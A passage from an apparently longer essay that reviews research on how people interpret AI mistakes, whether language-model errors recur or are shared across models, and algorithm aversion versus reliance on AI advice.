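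Their model has two parts. In the first, the observer assumes that all of an agent's answers reflect a single level of ability, so failing an easy question reveals more about that ability than failing a hard one. Suppose a strong system gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak system gets 70% and 20%. The weak system is six times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy question (30% against 5%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%).

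In the second part, the observer misjudges which questions are easy for an AI:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, an observer knows which tasks are hard for the AI. At λ = 1, the observer assumes that tasks are as hard for the AI as they are for humans, so an AI that gets a child's sum wrong looks weak at everything.

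Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got 82% of the problems right, and its failure rate was about the same on problems people found easy and problems they found hard. Participants first estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen human test-taker, had solved a very hard problem. They then saw how ChatGPT or that person had done on a different problem, and revised their estimate.

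Participants lost more confidence in both ChatGPT and the human after seeing them fail an easy problem than after seeing them fail a hard one. The easy and hard problems were 68 points apart in difficulty. Based on the published slopes, confidence was about 5 percentage points lower after the easy failure than after the hard one for ChatGPT, and about 11 points lower for the human. ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to human difficulty, so its difference should have been roughly zero, and people did read too much into its easy mistakes. But if anything, they relied on difficulty less than they did for a person, though the two slopes differ by only about one and a half standard errors, which may be chance. People seem to apply a weaker version of the human rule to AI, which is nearly the opposite of being especially ready to see its mistakes as damning. The rule was a reasonable starting point,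 since participants had no way of knowing that ChatGPT failed easy and hard problems equally often.

Projection can also make people overestimate an AI. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI, and see each time whether their choice succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% success against 66%) and the AI did much better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a "black box". The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but the difference also appeared in an earlier, larger sample. A participant who concludes that an AI can do easy problems because it can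 do hard ones is making the same inference as someone who dismisses an AI after a silly mistake.

The damage a silly mistake does to trust is clearest in Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of Dewey's real failures. Other parents had judged all the answers equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable failure than advice on baby food. Confidence in Dewey fell 80% further among parents who saw the stranger failures than among those who saw the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the second. Only 1.3% and 3.3% went on to use the chatbot, roughly 6 people and 15,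 so the evidence for an effect on actual use comes from very few parents.

As with the travel advice that invented information, people may attribute a strange answer to something inside the system because no ordinary human lapse explains it. However, the experiment didn't ask parents what they thought had gone wrong, and it had no human adviser for comparison.

Most errors don't affect people's expectations on other tasks nearly so widely. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most pairs picked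 at random, such as a question about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic, people didn't change their estimate at all.

Because changes were so rare, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to find the pairs most likely to produce one, and concentrated their survey on those. For 10,000 random pairs, the model predicted an average chance of a change of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These figures are probably too high for everyday use, since the survey favoured pairs that change minds, but participants' actual responses also changed more after errors. The difficulty of the question seems to matter too. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour would probably lower people's confidence in a model's chemistry, while a correct one would hardly affect it.

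A wrong answer may change more minds than a right one simply because it is more surprising to people who expect the model to be right. Vafa and colleagues didn't ask about human experts, so their results can't show that people draw wider conclusions from a model's mistakes than from a person's. They did find that people who see a model answer one question well can become overconfident about its answers to others. This is why GPT-4 matched people's expectations worst of the eight models they tested when decisions called for near certainty.

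*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that mistakes on easy tasks make people less willing to use a system than mistakes on hard tasks do. Easy mistakes look more revealing, and the researchers had expected them to discourage use more. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

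Participants bid less after more failures, with average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. They bid 23 cents on average after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.161). The estimate is imprecise, so failures on easy diagrams could still lower bids by about 3 cents more than failures on hard ones, roughly the effect of two additional failures. In a questionnaire, failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did, so they may have affected opinions without affecting bids.

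These results may differ from those of Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment partly because of the amount of evidence participants saw. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single success or failure and had to guess at the rest. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten attempts and a summary of the results, so they could count failures instead of reasoning from how silly each one looked. Averaging the bids may also have hidden some learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which would leave the average roughly unchanged.

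Anthis and colleagues suggest that an odd pattern of failures does little harm if people can easily learn where the tool fails. They propose testing this with a less obvious pattern, such as one based on unusual characters in the labels. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, done after the main analysis found no significant difference, but it is plausible that people who know little about AI judge such a mistake as they would if a person had made it.

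## When is it right to treat an AI error as a lasting defect?

People may be right to expect a machine's failure to recur more often than a person's, and recent measurements support part of that belief. A language model that gets a question wrong will often get the same question wrong again, but whether it also gets similar questions wrong depends on the kind of error.

An attribution bias is a systematic gap between the cause people infer and the evidence, so a single wrong guess is not enough. A claimant who sees one bad letter and concludes that the AI system always mishandles second jobs is guessing from little evidence and may just be unlucky. But if claimants in general judge eight in ten such errors to be lasting when only five in ten are, they are overestimating how many last, and this is a bias if they could have known better. Detecting it requires finding out how many of the errors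 really last.

### Why an AI error might last, or not

A language model's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training and then usually leaves unchanged until the next version. A clerk who misreads the second-job rule on Monday may hear a colleague explain it on Tuesday, but the model has the same weights on both days. Every office that uses the model also has the same weights, so they all share any fault in them.

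Telling the model about its mistake doesn't change the weights either. The correction works only within that conversation, unless someone stores it and supplies it again. The conversation can even make a mistake persist. In the coding tests in *Pigeonholing* (2026), models' accuracy on the next turn fell by 36% on average when the conversation contained their own mistakes from the previous five turns. A user who argues with a chatbot in one long conversation may therefore keep seeing an error that would disappear in a new one.

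There are just as many reasons why an error might not last. The model may have sampled a wrong answer by chance, or it may have responded badly to a phrase that the next user won't type. The file may have lacked a payslip, or a tool the model relies on, such as a tax-table lookup, may have failed. The developer may also replace the model within weeks.

Human errors have lasting causes too. A clerk who never understood the second-job rule can get it wrong for years, and some mistakes come from habits that most people share. In one test of easy questions, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Their error seems more likely to come from a common way of reading questions than from three separate lapses.

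### A simple model of recurrence

Suppose that the cause of an error persists with probability *s*. If it persists, the error recurs at rate *r*, and if it doesn't, the error recurs at a base rate *b*. The expected rate of recurrence is then:

*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In an example with invented numbers, *r* = 0.9, *b* = 0.05, and an observer thinks an AI's errors are twice as likely as a clerk's to have a lasting cause.

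| | *s* | Expected recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| AI, as the observer sees it | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| AI, in truth | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Clerk, as the observer sees it | 0.4 | 0.39 |

The observer is too pessimistic about the AI by 0.255. That figure comes from comparing the first row with the second, but an experiment that asks people about an AI and a clerk gives only the first and third rows. Those differ by 0.34, and how much of that gap is bias depends on the true *s* of both agents. If the AI's true *s* is 0.5 and the clerk's is 0.4, the observer is right about the clerk, and the correct gap is 0.085. If both are 0.5, there should be no gap, and the observer is too harsh on the AI and too lenient on the clerk. If the AI's is 0.8 and the clerk's is 0.4, the whole gap is justified, and someone who expected the same from both would be biased.

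Measuring any of this first requires deciding what counts as the same error. It could be an error on the same file, or an error on any file with a second job. It also requires choosing a period, since the next update may remove a cause that is certain to last until tomorrow.

### Running the same input again

The simplest test is to give the system the same file 20 times, in a new conversation each time. If the letter is wrong in 1 of the 20 runs, the original mistake was probably a lapse. A tendency to lapse once in 20 runs may be lasting too, but it is no worse than the base rate in the example. If the letter is wrong in all 20, something about this file reliably produces the error. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish these two cases but not to measure the error rate precisely, since 1 failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 25%. The original mistake shouldn't count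 as one of the 20, because it is the reason for running the test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested 18 current models six times on each of 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts came in families of four close variants, and the strictest score was the chance of getting all four variants right four times each. About half of what the models lost on this score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

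Kelly and colleagues' published scores imply that, for 17 of the 18 models, a failure would be followed by three more on the same prompt about 50% to 70% of the time. For the most accurate model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure is about 95%. If a model failed at random 5% of the time, three more failures would follow about once in 8,000 cases. So someone who sees one of these models fail has good reason to expect it to fail again on the same prompt. The figures may be too high for everyday errors, because the study kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed.

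Models also tend to repeat the same wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models on following paths through images and listing eight colours in order, three times per image. When two runs for the same image both failed, they gave an identical wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Blind guesses would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

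Longer tasks leave more room for chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models tasks that take many steps, such as changing a customer's flight booking, and ran each task five times. They turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Even so, agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, partly because of tiny differences in how the servers carry out the arithmetic. Results were more stable in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), on particle physics software, where 82.5% of 280 model-task combinations had the same outcome, pass or fail, in all five runs.

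In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part (statistical bias) and a random part (variance). They found that the random share grew as models spent longer reasoning or acting, and that it sometimes grew with model size. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding about size in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They point out that a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score for randomness, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. The measure therefore tends to rise as models become more accurate, even if they contradict themselves less.

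This objection is serious if the aim is to rank models by how erratic they are. It matters less to someone who has just seen an error and wants to know whether it was a lapse, since one wrong answer in nine is a lapse. The objection also doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which should have lowered the measure. So a mistake at the end of a long chain of reasoning is probably weaker evidence of a lasting defect than a mistake in a short answer.

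### Changing the wording and the case

A model may fail on the same file 20 times without having a general problem with second jobs. To find out whether it has one, a tester has to reword the request and try other files.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared the effect of rewording a question with the effect of repeating it unchanged. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Across the models tested, the outcome depended on the wording for a median of 55% of these questions, and for 20% to 24% of the questions in two sets of maths problems. Sometimes a model failed the original wording of a question but passed most of the others, or the reverse. An observer who saw only the original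 failure would have a poor idea of what the model can do.

A lasting fault can be narrow. Kelly and colleagues tested models on families of four closely related prompts. For the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its close variants (a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20). When one of these models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one prompt and got the other three right every time.

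Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, found nearly the opposite in work much closer to that of the benefits office. They tested models on 47 questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications, such as which deposits count as large, and repeated each question with different sets of invented documents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got a question wrong for one applicant, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong for a second applicant as when it had got the first one right. Given its overall error rate of about 23%, that means it got the second applicant wrong roughly 76% of the time after an error and 7% of the time after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral Small, the lowest of the seven models.

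Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of the errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. The ratios alone don't prove this, because a model that guessed on hard questions and knew the answers to easy ones would also make its errors in pairs. But the researchers also read Gemini's reasoning for 36 wrong answers and found general misconceptions, such as the belief that all wire transfers are international.

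I think the two results differ mainly because they involve different kinds of error. About three-quarters of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' tests were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects. A miscount in one picture reveals little about the next, but a false belief about wire transfers will affect every bank statement that includes a wire transfer. In the benefits office, misreading a digit on a payslip is like the miscount, and misunderstanding the second-job rule is like the false belief.

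These results also bear on a well-known account of how AI and human mistakes differ, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025). Schneier and Sanders argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with tiredness and often come with an admission of ignorance. They write that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times, "without any clustering around particular topics", and with complete confidence.

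The claim about clustering now looks wrong, because the models Kelly and colleagues tested made most of their mistakes on images and very few in maths and symbol manipulation. People found the image questions easiest and did worst on maths and reasoning. AI mistakes therefore cluster where people wouldn't expect them from human experience, which may be why they seem random. The claim about confidence also needs qualifying. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, though nobody checked how often the models hedged when they were right.

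Schneier and Sanders's practical advice is sounder. They recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, which a human clerk would not tolerate.

### Restoring the context and trying the next version

Neither test so far separates a fault in the system from a fault in its circumstances. If the payslip is illegible, the letter may come out wrong 20 times out of 20, however one words the request. To tell the two apart, the office can supply a clean scan and run the file again. If the errors stop, the scan was the cause, and the defect will last only as long as the office keeps using that scanner. The same check works for a missing document or a broken tool. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20% and found that most agents coped well, so tool faults may explain fewer errors than one would think. Many of the models coped worse with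 reworded instructions than with failing tools.

The last test is to run the file on the next version of the model, which may arrive soon. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested for their November 2026 paper, 16 came out after the team finished writing the prompts in late July. An update can remove many errors. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 14.3% of the runs, and its successor, Fable 5.2, failed 6.6%. *ProbeLLM* (2026) sorts models' failures into clusters of related mistakes, and counts 16 clusters for GPT-3.5 but only 5 for GPT-5.2. But some weaknesses carried over from one version to the next.

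Updates also introduce errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right under the old version and is wrong under the new one. Such losses can be large even when the new version is better overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a regression rate of 22.6% in relevance judgements for the move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. For the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the rate was 4.8% or 11.5%, depending on the prompting method. An office that updates its system should therefore rerun the files the old version got right as well as those it got wrong.

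### Errors that different models share

Kelley's method also uses information on consensus. If a second model gets the same file wrong, the file may be misleading, or the two models may share a fault.

Language models often share faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus an expected 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly,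 while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The rate at which pairs of models fail together would have predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Switching to a different maker's model helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Suppose two models each accept 25% of false statements. When the first accepts a particular false statement, the chance that the second also accepts it rises from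 25% to about 52% within a family and about 45% across families.

Human errors seem to overlap less, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. This gives some support to the people in Longoni and colleagues' studies who generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. The support is limited because state benefits software isn't a language model, and because shared errors are errors on the same question. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with hardly any failures on the other three. So if one model gets a claimant's file wrong, that is a reason to expect a second model to get the same file wrong, but not everyone's.

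A difference in how people explain AI and human errors is therefore not by itself a bias. The half-point gap in expected recurrence between the hotel robot and the employee could be too large, too small or about right. Researchers can now measure how often an AI repeats an error by rerunning the model, but comparable data on people is mostly missing. Kelly and colleagues put each original question to four different people, once each, so their results show how often people err but not how often the same person repeats an error. Repetition would also be harder to measure in people, since a clerk who gets the same file 20 times will remember it.

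## Do people stop relying on AI after seeing it err?

People rely less on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even if they have also watched it beat a human. This finding gave rise to the term "algorithm aversion", which means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well. However, later work found that people who haven't seen an algorithm's results often give its advice more weight than a person's. It also found that many people underuse good AI advice for reasons unrelated to its mistakes, such as too much faith in their own judgement.

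### Betting on the model or the human

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real applicants and predicted the applicant's later performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built on the same kinds of data also made predictions.

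In the first stage, one group made 15 forecasts and saw the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third made their own forecasts and saw both the model's and the right answers, and a control group skipped the stage. In the second stage, participants could earn a dollar for each of ten forecasts that fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten, and this choice was the measure of reliance.

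The model's forecasts were more accurate than the human forecasts in every study. On the student task, the human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's. In Studies 3a and 3b, where the task was to rank the 50 US states by their number of departing airline passengers, they had 90 to 97% more error. Yet in all four studies that varied participants' experience, those who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who hadn't. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce how often participants chose the human. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better, but the group as a whole was still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen its results. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the aversion to the model appeared under each of three payment rules.

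The effect was much weaker on the airline task. The published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in Study 1, but only 0.12 in Study 3a and 0.15 in Study 3b. Among Study 3a participants who had seen the model win, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). Dietvorst and colleagues had also obtained weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people as Study 3b, where the difference was significant (p = 0.002). The effect may have been smaller because the airline model had a larger lead, which would be a sensible reaction by participants. But the airline participants also came from an online labour platform rather than a university laboratory, and they bet on a single forecast.

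No group saw a model with a perfect record, so the studies compare seeing an imperfect record with seeing no record. The conclusion that the errors made people rely less on the model is therefore an inference, though a natural one.

### Smaller errors, larger losses

In every study except Study 4, the human forecaster was the participant. Someone who keeps choosing their own forecasts after a run of bad ones may be protecting their self-esteem, whatever they think of machines. To remove this motive in Study 4, Dietvorst and colleagues matched each of 354 new participants with one from Study 1, showed them exactly what that person had seen, and had them choose between the model and that person. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it.

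Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table shows how much lower the average rating was among those who had seen that forecaster perform, calculated from the published group averages.

| Study | Human forecaster | Human's extra error | Confidence lost in model | Confidence lost in human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | The participant | 15% | 0.54 | 0.09 |
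| 3a (airlines) | The participant | 97% | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 3b (airlines) | The participant | 90% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 4 (students) | A stranger | 15% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Participants lost about twice as much confidence in a stranger who made mistakes as participants in Study 1 had lost in themselves, so self-regard probably explains some of the leniency. It can't explain all of it, because participants in Study 4 lost more than twice as much confidence in the model as in the stranger, even though the model's errors were smaller. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing a forecaster, and some may have adjusted them to justify the choice.

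People had started with far too much confidence in the model, so losing some of it was not in itself a mistake. In Study 4, the control group thought that the model would land within 5 percentiles of the truth 53% of the time and the human 45% of the time. Judging by the average bonuses, the true rates were about 18% and 14%. Participants who had watched only the model put its rate at 38%, and those who had watched only the human put the human's at 37%. Both estimates were more accurate than the control group's but still far too high, and the estimate for the human was slightly further off. As with the hotel check-in, part of the gap between how people judged the human and the machine comes from leniency towards the human rather than harshness towards the machine.

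People also expected more of the model to begin with, so their expectations could drop further. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to manage 17 themselves. Participants who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15 from the model, and those who had seen only their own expected 8 from themselves. (The true figures were 6 and 2.) Expectations were therefore lower by about half in both cases. As in Jones-Jang and Park's second experiment, disappointment could explain the drop without any belief in a permanent fault.

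Participants who had seen the model perform still expected it to get nearly twice as many states right as they would, which ought to have been enough reason to bet on it. Among those in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. People apparently picked the model only if it seemed clearly better, and it no longer did once they had seen its record.

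### Beliefs about who learns

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants in Studies 2 to 4 to compare the model and the human forecaster on specific abilities. Participants rated each ability from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), with 3 meaning they are equal.

| Ability | Study 2 | Study 3a | Study 3b | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from mistakes | 3.91 | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.81 |
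| Getting better with practice | 3.85 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Finding underappreciated candidates | 3.74 | not asked | not asked | 4.04 |
| Detecting exceptions | 3.55 | 3.02 | 2.98 | 3.91 |
| Treating each case individually | 3.60 | 2.94 | 2.89 | 3.48 |
| Weighing attributes appropriately | 2.98 | 2.50 | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Avoiding obvious mistakes | 2.68 | 2.64 | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| Weighing information consistently | 2.33 | 2.49 | 2.29 | 2.05 |

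The first two rows concern stability, and they are the only abilities on which participants favoured the human in all four studies. On Weiner's account, people with these beliefs would see the model's record as a better guide to its future performance than the human's record is to theirs. They could see the human make larger errors than the model and still hope the human would do better next time.

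That hope had little basis in these experiments. Participants couldn't learn from the ten paid forecasts because they got no feedback during them, and the airline studies had only one paid forecast. Practice with feedback barely helped. In Study 2, participants' average error was 29.1 percentiles in the practice stage and 28.6 in the paid stage, while the model's was 22.6 in both.

Dietvorst and colleagues call these questions "purely exploratory". On average, participants held the belief, but this doesn't show that those who held it more strongly were more likely to reject the model. Experiments that change what people believe about an algorithm's ability to learn are a better test of whether the belief matters.

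### When people prefer the algorithm

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants estimated a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts. They then received advice and could revise the estimate. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved towards the advice:

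weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

By this measure, the caseworker who lowered their figure from £400 to £390 after seeing the AI's £341 gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.17. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The two sets of experiments differ in what participants knew. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen how accurate the algorithm was. Neither had Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, and consistent with Logg and colleagues' results, they had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 in Study 1, and 3.75 against 2.92 in Study 3b).

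The studies also differ in whose judgement the algorithm was compared with. In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, it was other people's. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's judgement than when it was their own.

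The results also depend on how reliance is measured. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 may be giving it more weight than they would a person's, but they still trust their own view more. If they had to bet entirely on the algorithm's answer or their own, they would probably choose their own. Researchers would count the first result as appreciation of algorithms and the second as aversion to them.

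### The pooled evidence

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, used a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in total, to try to reconcile such results. They propose that people prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task requires attention to the individual. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy and job interviews.

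When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and when either failed, they preferred humans by 0.50. This means a randomly chosen rating of an AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. In a check that excluded eight outliers, the 80% prediction interval for studies meeting both conditions ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study that met them could still find some aversion to AI.

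The framework covers kinds of task and doesn't address what happens after an error. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists no tested factor that records whether participants had seen the AI fail. But the framework fits Dietvorst and colleagues' results rather well if seeing errors lowers perceived capability. People who hadn't seen the model perform thought it was a better forecaster than the human. Those who had seen it rated the two about equal, so the first condition no longer held, and they chose the human. The second condition may help explain why the aversion was weaker on the airline task, because participants thought humans were better at treating students individually but saw no such advantage with states.

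This interpretation was made after the results were known. The studies differ in capability and the need for personal attention, but also in many other ways, so the meta-analysis can't show that changing either one would change what people prefer.

A second meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human doing the same job, by 0.15 standard deviations. The effects varied widely, with the middle half ranging from −0.43 to 0.26. The average gap also shrank by about 0.02 standard deviations per year of publication. At that rate it would disappear in seven or eight years, but studies published in different years also differ in ways that the analysis may not account for.

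Li and colleagues also found that people accepted AI more readily, by 0.48 standard deviations, when they perceived it as more capable than humans at the task. But when the researchers classified systems as reliable, with few errors, or not, they found no detectable effect on acceptance. Perhaps people care less about how often an AI fails than about whether a human would fail more. The classification may also have been too crude, since it put every study in one of only two categories.

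With the other factors held constant, acceptance was 0.27 standard deviations lower in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes. Questionnaires may therefore overstate people's willingness to rely on AI.

Most of this research predates current language models. Dietvorst and colleagues used a statistical formula that predicted one outcome, and Logg and colleagues published three years before ChatGPT's release. The articles in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022. Li and colleagues classed the AI as general-purpose, a category that includes ChatGPT, in only 37 of their 287 effects. Regular chatbot users have already seen many mistakes and kept using chatbots, so they may react to another mistake differently from newcomers seeing their first few. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, participants bid less for the diagram tool after more failures,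 but there was no human illustrator for comparison.

### Distrust of AI or faith in oneself?

A person who relies too little on good advice may think poorly of the adviser or too highly of their own judgement. To tell these two causes apart, researchers need to know what the person thought before getting the advice and how good the advice was.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to look at chest X-rays and estimate the probability that each patient had a given abnormality, sometimes with an AI's estimate and sometimes without. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. Judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved closer to them but became no more accurate on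 average.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

final log-odds = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × the radiologist's own log-odds

Log-odds are a way of writing probabilities so that separate pieces of evidence can be added up. A radiologist who weighed all the evidence correctly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. Ignoring the AI lowers *b*, and overconfidence in one's own reading raises *d* above 1.

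The best-fitting values were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, which means these radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own reading slightly less than it deserved. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The correct final estimate is 69%, but with the fitted weights it would be about 34%. Almost all of this error comes from underweighting the AI's evidence.

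The radiologists also made a second error, which the example leaves out because it assumes independent evidence. A radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's own estimate already includes much of what the AI detects. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence and counted the shared part twice. This helps to explain why AI assistance improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, but reduced it when the AI was unsure. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

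Overconfidence therefore doesn't explain the radiologists' low reliance, but it does explain the same behaviour in amateur fact-checkers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants judge whether statements were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. Participants again used the AI too little, and when it was confident they were less accurate than it would have been alone. But this time they gave the AI's predictions about the right weight and their own information far too much. Interviewed by Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggests that radiologists learn how far to trust their own eyes by reading X-rays all day, practice that amateur fact-checkers don't have.

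Neither experiment varied whether people had seen the AI make mistakes. The radiologists had read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output before they began, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought it inaccurate. So people can underuse an AI by a wide margin without having caught it in an error or having a low opinion of it.

Some of Dietvorst and colleagues' results also point to self-confidence. In Study 2, participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than those with stricter targets. The easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67 out of 5) but made no real difference to their confidence in the model. Overconfidence can't account for the main result, though, because seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model without raising confidence in the human. That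 drop in confidence statistically explained part of the drop in reliance. Self-confidence may explain why so many people chose their own forecasts before seeing the model perform, and the model's record may explain why more people did so afterwards.

The most recent evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the weight it deserved, close to the radiologists' 0.26 despite the very different people and task. Those using GPT-4o would have done better if they had always accepted its answers.

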